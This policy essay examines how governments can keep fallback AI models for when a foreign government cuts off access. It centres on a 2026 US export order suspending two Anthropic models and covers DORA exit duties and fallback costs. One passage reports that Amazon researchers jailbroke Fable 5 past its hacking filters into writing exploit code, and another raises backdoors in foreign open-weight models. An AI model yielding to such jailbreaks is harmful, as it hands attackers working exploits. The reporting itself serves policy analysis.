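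CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud-based servers, so a government body can run a downloaded model itself. CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's published results, which would be a sensible first step for any office. But a fallback hosted on a commercial cloud fails if that cloud fails, and an office that plans to rent machines only when it needs them may find too few available because others are trying to rent them at the same time.

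### If the best open models are Chinese

The strongest open-weight models mostly come from China. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable when it was released. Its successor, GLM-5.3, leads on cyber skills, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Z.ai, a Beijing company on the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist, makes both models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the United States is repeating its mistake with Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought these companies' cheap network equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees warn that people can copy, adapt and rename a model until nobody can trace it, that replacing one can take months, and that ordinary tests may miss differences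 in how it behaves. They add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Some of these worries are less serious for a fallback than for a main system. If Beijing blocked new releases, a ministry could make do with the version it has. If the model runs on machines without an internet connection, it can't send claimants' records anywhere. The office can also compare the fallback's labels with the main system's every week.

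A backdoor is harder to rule out, and isolating the machines wouldn't stop a compromised model from giving bad advice. The risk is small when the model labels benefit claims and a human can check a sample, but large when an intelligence service uses it to analyse China. A state might also ban Chinese models during a crisis, when it would most want its fallback.

A state wary of Chinese models could accept a weaker one from elsewhere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 141 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, below the Chinese Kimi K2.6 at 152 but above GPT-4.1, OpenAI's hosted model from April 2025. The House committee says America has no open-weight alternative that is competitive in price and performance. That matters more to a company choosing its main model than to a state choosing a fallback, which only has to be good enough for the weeks when the main system is unavailable.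 An office can test this by running the fallback for a day.

### Exit duties in law

Banks in the European Union already have to plan for losing a technology supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to most financial firms since January 2025, sets out duties that a government could adopt for its own offices:

- Before signing, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether it already relies on the same supplier or closely connected ones.
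- For services behind a critical or important function, the contract must provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps working.
- The firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must identify alternatives, and test and review its plans.
- It must test its continuity plans at least once a year, and again after substantial changes to the systems behind critical functions.

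The last duty suits AI particularly well, because a new version of a model can easily be a substantial change. A transition period would not help if the supplier's home government had forbidden the service. DORA also does not specify what counts as a sufficient test of an exit plan. A ministry that adopted the rule should define this, for example by requiring each essential service to run on its fallback for one full day a year, at normal volume, and to publish the results.

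American rules concentrate on making it easier to leave a supplier. OMB's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells civilian agencies to write AI contracts that protect them from *lock-in*, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays. The contracts should cover matters including knowledge transfer from the supplier, the ability to move data and models elsewhere, and clear pricing. These terms would help the benefits office take its records and test claims to another company. But they can't make a hosted model portable if the developer won't release the weights, and an agency could comply fully without ever having tried to work without its system. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, so it did not cover the classified networks the Pentagon had come to depend on.

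### Whether a fallback is worth the money

Governments often buy AI to save money, and a fallback spends some of that money on people and machines that do nothing most of the time. The benefits office can check whether a fallback is worth the expense by estimating the harm it would prevent. In the earlier example, running without the system did €400,000 of harm a day with a poor fallback and €50,000 with a good one. If the office expects one 18-day outage every ten years, the good fallback prevents €350,000 × 18 = €6.3 million of harm each decade, or €630,000 a year. On these figures, keeping all 60 former sorters on the payroll at €40,000 each would not be worth it, because it would cost €2.4 million a year. Paying the same 60 people €250 a day for four practice days a year would cost only €60,000. This would be excellent value if they came when called and could still do the work, and the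 practice days would show whether they could.

The estimate leaves out some benefits. A good fallback lets officials suspend a faulty system on much weaker evidence, and it strengthens the office's position when the supplier wants to raise its prices. The estimate also relies on a guess about how often long outages happen. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, treats the shutdown bills in Congress as a new reason for organisations to plan for losing a model, and any such law would raise that guess slightly.

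A fallback will usually perform worse than the system it replaces, but the alternative during an outage is no service, which is sometimes better. If an office's fraud detection system fails, a hurried substitute might stop payments to people who have done nothing wrong. The office would do better to keep paying everyone what they received last month and look for fraud later. This rule costs nothing to prepare, but the office will lose some money to fraud while it applies.

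The objection is strongest for work that people never did by hand. A security team that uses AI to examine every connection on a government network can't go back to an earlier method, because nobody ever examined them all. Staff could watch the most important machines and disconnect some of the rest, but only another model could take over the whole job. The state therefore has to pay for a second system that is already running, preferably with a different host and home government, or accept switching off parts of the network when the first system stops.

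## When a foreign government cuts off access, and what states can do about it

Since the US order against Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026, a finance ministry can no longer call the risk of a foreign government cutting off access hypothetical. States can protect against that risk by paying for a backup model from a developer based in a different country.

### From release to shutdown in three days

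Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict filters against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending computer networks. The US government and Britain's AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release (Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

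Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Accounts differ on what happened after the government learned of this. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports an official's claim that the administration pressed Anthropic to pause the models and the company declined. The person close to Anthropic described daily meetings since officials contacted the company on Friday 12 June. Both accounts could be true if the request and the refusal came that day.

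At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever located, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

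Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign citizens in the United States. So the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. A French engineer at an American company on the list could now use the model, while the French government still needed a licence. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to return. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports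 that a set of American organisations had regained access, and that the company was still coordinating with the US government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

OpenAI was affected too. It limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A ministry that lost access to Fable 5 and tried to switch to OpenAI's newest model could have been denied access to that as well.

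The June order probably did little damage to public services. The models had been available for only three days, so hardly any office could have depended on them, and those that had tried Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8. Network defenders lost more, and over 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Public services would find it much harder to cope with an order against all of a supplier's models after years of use.

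### Several reasons and an old law

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave no facts to support it. The official cited by RedState gave another reason, which was that the models had to stay restricted until the US government had strengthened its own defences, and that this could take several weeks. Anthropic understood the reason to be the jailbreak that Amazon had found.

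Each reason for the order implies a different condition for lifting it. If the worry was foreign armies, the order could end once Anthropic could screen its users. If the worry was that American networks weren't ready, it could end once officials had patched them. If the problem was the jailbreak, a better filter would be enough. A foreign government office deciding how long its fallback had to last could not tell which condition to wait for.

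The controls ended after Anthropic built a better filter and made some promises. The company says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Foreign users regained access to a slightly different product and had no say in the terms.

Anthropic also says that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. The company has an interest in making this claim, but it is specific enough for the government to have checked. If the claim is right, the order denied attackers very little. Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases. The government could reply that one narrow jailbreak may lead to worse ones, and that three days after a launch nobody knows how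 much worse. This is a fair argument for a short pause, but it only weakly supports one with no end date.

This was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It had not previously applied one to every foreigner in the world.

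Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions that the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is a poor fit for cutting off civilian users such as a hospital in Leeds. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. The essay adds that the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence.

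Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. The United States could therefore cut off its allies without the formal agreement of the State Department, which manages its alliances.

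### What an ally could see, and where it could appeal

The order met two of the conditions for a justified suspension reasonably well. Everybody soon knew who had made the decision, and customers could fall back on the older models. But the order had no trigger defined in advance, no time limit, no independent review and no published test for restoring access. It was also far too broad if the danger came from Chinese and Russian intelligence. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, suggests that the department may mainly have wanted the models offline. If so, the order covered foreigners because export law was the tool available, and the allies lost access almost by accident.

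A foreign government could see very little of this at the time. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and the Commerce Department did not publish it. Until journalists obtained copies a few days later, an embassy in Washington had only Anthropic's summary. Members of Congress knew little more. On 18 June, four of them, from both parties, asked Lutnick for the technical evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of the person who would decide. They also asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

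A foreign government could not appeal either. The letter included licence application instructions for Anthropic, not for its customers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later. The export control statute also exempts most decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. The main remaining claims are that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. These are hard for a foreign ministry to bring and slow for anyone. In practice, an ally could only complain through diplomatic channels.

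Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch", Sobhan reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes European governments as frustrated by Washington's changes of direction and still demanding access to Mythos. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". He pointed out that the same administration wanted to export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

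The order ended with new commitments from Anthropic, which agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal". A foreign ministry that uses Anthropic's models therefore depends partly on an agreement between the company and the US government that either side could break.

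### The prosecutor's email

An official of a foreign institution had already lost access to an American service because of American sanctions. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. American companies generally may not provide services to anyone under such sanctions.

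That May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both accounts agree that Khan lost his Microsoft email, but together they leave it unclear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), from an Australian defence think tank, says the sanctions halted parts of the court's operations, which goes further than Microsoft's account.

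By the end of October 2025, the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany, without waiting to see whether the next round would be worse.

Khan had some protections that Anthropic's foreign customers lacked. The United States publishes the names of the people it sanctions and the order that authorises the sanctions, and a sanctioned person can petition the Treasury to be removed from the list. But a contract would not have protected Khan any better than it protected Anthropic's customers.

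The cases also differ in how precisely the supplier could comply. Khan had a named account, so the supplier could disconnect him without affecting the rest of the court. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it had to disconnect everyone. More precise compliance could make a foreign state's position worse. In June American companies lost the models too, and executives at firms including Nvidia and Adobe lobbied to get them back. If Anthropic had been able to identify the Americans among its users, most of those firms would have kept their access and had less reason to complain. Nobody can know whether the order would then have lasted longer, but a government that relies on a foreign model has some reason to worry if the supplier becomes able to verify nationality.

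### Weaponized interdependence

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Economic networks tend to grow unevenly. A new bank joins the payment network that most banks already use, which makes that network more attractive to the next bank, until a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A state can exploit a hub if it has jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies needed to give it orders.

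A state that controls the hub of a network can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, and can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the *panopticon effect*. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after pressure from the United States and an EU decision.

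The leading AI companies are hubs of this kind, and the "is informed" letter shows that Washington has a legal tool for giving them orders at short notice. The June case was an example of the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect gets less attention, but the conditions for it exist too. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. Both measures are sensible defences against hackers, but they also mean that a defence ministry that asks the model about weaknesses in its own network leaves a record of those questions with a foreign company, and the questions may look much like a hacker's. Nothing suggests that Washington has used such records to spy on allies.

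China can do the same with other hubs. In 2025 it extended its export controls on rare earth elements even to foreign products containing traces of Chinese material, as *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) notes. The paper argues that almost every country now depends on the United States, China or both, which it calls the "N-2 problem". It considers this worse than depending on the dollar, because AI becomes embedded in hospitals, courts and tax offices, and changing AI systems costs far more than redrafting contracts in another currency. Such high switching costs are plausible for a whole cloud platform but less so for a model alone, since some American agencies changed models within days after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

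A state that uses a chokepoint also gives everyone else a reason to find a way around it. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, reports that the possibility of losing the American GPS signal led Europe to fund its own satellite system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou for the same reason. Europe committed to Galileo in the early 2000s and began offering services in 2016, and the system is still useful a decade later. But an AI model that took that long to build would be long out of date when it was finished, and the country would then have to keep replacing it.

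### Building a national model

Politicians and experts have proposed at least six ways to reduce this vulnerability.

| Response | Main cost | Who can use it | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a national model | Billions of dollars for a leading one | Rich states | Routine work continues, but nothing replaces Mythos 5 |
| Run American models locally | Machines, fees, American conditions | States that Washington trusts | Copies already delivered keep working |
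| Join an American-led coalition | Less freedom to regulate | States with something to contribute | No visible benefit |
| Use rules, markets and pooled computing | Shared machines, long negotiations | Large markets acting together | Little, unless the machines already exist |
| Sort functions by the control they need | Staff time, then fallbacks | Any state | Fewer essential services at risk |
| Agree guarantees between governments | Whatever the stronger state asks for | Allies with something to offer | Notice or an exemption, if the promise holds |

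The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. Song and colleagues estimate that the chips alone for Colossus 2, a computing centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI, probably cost more than $6 billion. In a country of ten million people, that would be more than $600 per person, before electricity or engineers.

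A more modest model costs much less, and France's Mistral and the Emirates' Falcon show that other countries can produce one. A national model would have kept working in June. That would have been enough for the hypothetical benefits office, which needs only adequate summaries, but it would not have helped a cyber agency that wanted Mythos 5 because no other model was as good at finding flaws.

A country that builds its own model still depends on the US government if the model runs on American chips, because the Commerce Department has long experience of blocking chip exports. The country does gain time, though. An export ban doesn't switch off chips that are already installed, so the model would fall behind over a year or two instead of becoming unavailable immediately.

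### American models under local control

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, offers a cheaper route. At a summit in India in February 2026, he told governments to adopt the best American systems now while their own companies develop alternatives. The administration's American AI Exports Program would supply infrastructure, models and applications in packages adapted to each country's needs. He promised "sovereign models" and "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control", as consensusdrift quotes him.

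In June, this would have helped only a ministry that held the weights on its own machines. It could have kept using the version it had, provided the supplier could not disable it remotely. A ministry using a hosted American model in a local data centre would still have lost access, because the American supplier would have had to obey the order. The University of Surrey analysis also recommends deploying advanced models locally, as protection against a "foreign kill switch".

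But getting a model's weights is much harder than renting access. A developer would worry that a foreign data centre might leak its most valuable asset. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, since they are the technology itself. So the US government would probably have to approve each delivery, and would attach conditions. Song and colleagues report that the United Arab Emirates got secure access to advanced American computing by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. A government that wants good relations with both powers might be unwilling to accept such conditions.

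An ally that fell out with Washington would also stop getting new versions. A benefits office could tolerate that, but it would be a serious loss for people defending networks against attackers who have the latest model.

### Joining a coalition

Eleven days after the order, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap. He argued that countries which try to own their computing, data and models will spend fortunes on small copies of last year's technology. He wants them to seek "innovation sovereignty", the power to create something new, inside trusted coalitions such as Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs.

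The warning about expensive copies is sound, as the cost of Colossus 2 suggests, but Pax Silica membership did not protect countries' access in June. Japan, Britain, Australia and other members lost Fable 5 when everybody else did, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. On 25 June, with Fable 5 still offline, the State Department held a Pax Silica summit in Washington at which 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI. Helberg told them that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". Asked about Anthropic, a State Department representative said that American dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)).

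Helberg also said Washington had been careful about releasing its most advanced models so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack. This is a serious argument, since a model that finds flaws in American software finds them in European software too. But the friends and partners also needed the model so they could find those flaws before attackers did.

By signing the June declaration, members of Pax Silica committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Bean considers the group useful in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but reports that critics call it non-binding and US-centric. Because the declaration is non-binding, the United States can ignore it as easily as a small state can.

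The coalition could be worth more to members that control a chokepoint of their own. One Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Such members could ask for secure access to models in exchange for secure supplies. Kazakhstan or Costa Rica, which also signed, would find this much harder.

### Rules, markets and shared machines

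The European Union has often made foreign companies follow its rules by threatening to exclude them from a large market. This would not have worked in June, when Washington ordered two AI models out of the European market and no EU rule could keep them there. García-Herrero and Dutta explain why by scoring seven economies on eleven layers of AI production and seven kinds of governance. The EU is a leader on five kinds of governance but weak on nine layers of production.

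Europe's threat to fine Anthropic for leaving could not have changed the decision, because the company would rather pay the fine than commit a crime under US law. Only pressure on Washington could have changed it. The Strategist doubts that a middle power should try such pressure. Australia might offer or withhold critical minerals, but these don't give it enough leverage over a country that controls the leading models, and threatening to withhold them could damage the alliance it relies on.

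García-Herrero and Dutta propose backing the rules with a small amount of shared computing power. They compare it to a spare wheel, which gets a driver to the next exit but isn't meant for the whole journey. During a disruption, a group of states could keep its critical work running on these shared machines and negotiate without desperation. They claim only that this makes dependence reversible. Their model is Airbus, in which European countries each built part of an aircraft that none could have built alone. They acknowledge that Airbus is an unusually successful example, and that a member might leave once it had enough machines for itself.

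Pooling chips would not reduce the number states need if they all lost access at once. Suppose five states each need 1,000 chips to keep essential services running without their foreign supplier. If each state lost its supplier at a different time, a pool of 1,000 or 2,000 chips might serve all five. But an American order against all foreigners would hit the five at once, and they would need all 5,000. They could still save money by buying in bulk and sharing engineers, which is a good reason to pool.

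The machines also need a model to run. An open-weight model is the obvious choice, and many of the best are Chinese. According to the University of Surrey analysis, the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, it could end up controlling both their main supply of models and their fallback.

### Deciding which functions need control

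Five months before the order, Song and colleagues published a paper describing three positions a state can take. It can *control* a system directly, so that no foreign provider can withdraw it. It can *steer* a system through regulation, purchasing or standards without owning it. Or it can *depend* on foreign suppliers, preferably after negotiating a part in building the system instead of just buying it. A country would choose a position separately for each layer, such as energy, chips, data or models. Japan, for example, invests in its own fallback computers while remaining closely tied to foreign supply chains.

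Any state can do this sorting, and it takes few resources. It is more useful if a government also sorts its public functions by how soon each would fail without its model and what could replace the model. A government that had done this before June would have known on the first evening which offices to call.

Cyber defence is the difficult case because a state especially wants control there, since an attacker may strike when a foreign supplier is unavailable. But the best models for the work are American, and sorting cannot create a substitute. Song and colleagues respond that failing to use the best systems is itself a threat to sovereignty, and make access to them their top recommendation. The Strategist replies that a capability a country must bargain for is not sovereign, and wants Australia to build its own in the areas that matter most. Both are right about the danger they describe.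 A sensible cyber agency would use the best American model while it can, and spend some of what it saves on basic precautions that work without one. The University of Surrey analysis argues that the attacks documented so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, so fixing these buys more protection than spending the same money on training a model.

### Whether a guarantee can be believed

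The University of Surrey analysis recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on contracts with companies. This approach at least deals with the government that gave the order in June, which none of the American proposals does. As consensusdrift points out, neither Kratsios nor Helberg says how a partner can be sure that the United States won't withdraw the technology.

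A stronger state will usually keep a promise as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In an emergency, the gain from cutting everyone off may look very large, so a promise never to do so is the least believable kind. Recent experience is not encouraging, since Washington reversed its position within about three weeks on early access to new models for Britain, one of its closest allies, as Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) also reports.

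Allies could make a guarantee more believable by tying it to something the United States wants, such as Dutch chip machines or British testing, so that the United States would have more to lose by breaking it. They could also ask Congress to write the guarantee into law, since a new administration may not keep its predecessor's promise, although Congress can also change its mind. Or they could ask for a more limited guarantee.

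A promise of notice is easier to keep than a promise of permanent supply. If the benefits office needs six weeks to connect and test another model, 60 days' notice would let it switch without interrupting payments. But Washington would be unlikely to wait 60 days before acting against a model it considered dangerous. The letter of 26 June suggests another option, since it exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff. An ally could ask the Commerce Department to put its cyber agency and a few essential services on such a list in advance, after whatever security checks Washington wants. This exemption would take away little of the order's benefit to the United States, so Washington would be less tempted to ignore it.

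Even a good guarantee shouldn't replace a fallback. In the earlier example, a good fallback prevented €6.3 million of harm in an 18-day outage, and the practice days needed to maintain it cost €60,000 a year. If a guarantee made such outages ten times rarer, from one a decade to one a century, the fallback would still prevent €63,000 of harm a year on average, just enough to cover the practice days. Cancelling them would save money only if the guarantee were more reliable than that, and an office has no good way to measure how reliable a guarantee is.

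The allies with the most to offer could get the most believable guarantees, and they are also best able to build alternatives. A poor country with no chip industry or testing institute would have to rely mainly on open-weight models, trained staff and whatever its neighbours will share.

### What allies had agreed by December 2026

In November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a new agreement under Pax Silica. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories agreed to do more to protect sensitive AI technology that would give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, they will set up working groups, and Helberg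 expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week.

The reported commitments concern keeping the technology away from adversaries. The reports mention no promise by the United States to keep supplying its partners, to warn them before cutting them off, or to hear an appeal. The declaration might still help partners indirectly. Lutnick's letter gave the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence as its reason, so a partner that can show its data centres are secure has a better case for an exemption next time.

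By early December, the United States had made no publicly known guarantee of access to AI models. The Commerce Department had not given up the power it used in June, so a foreign ministry that signed a contract for an American model in December still had to plan for losing access at an hour or two's notice.
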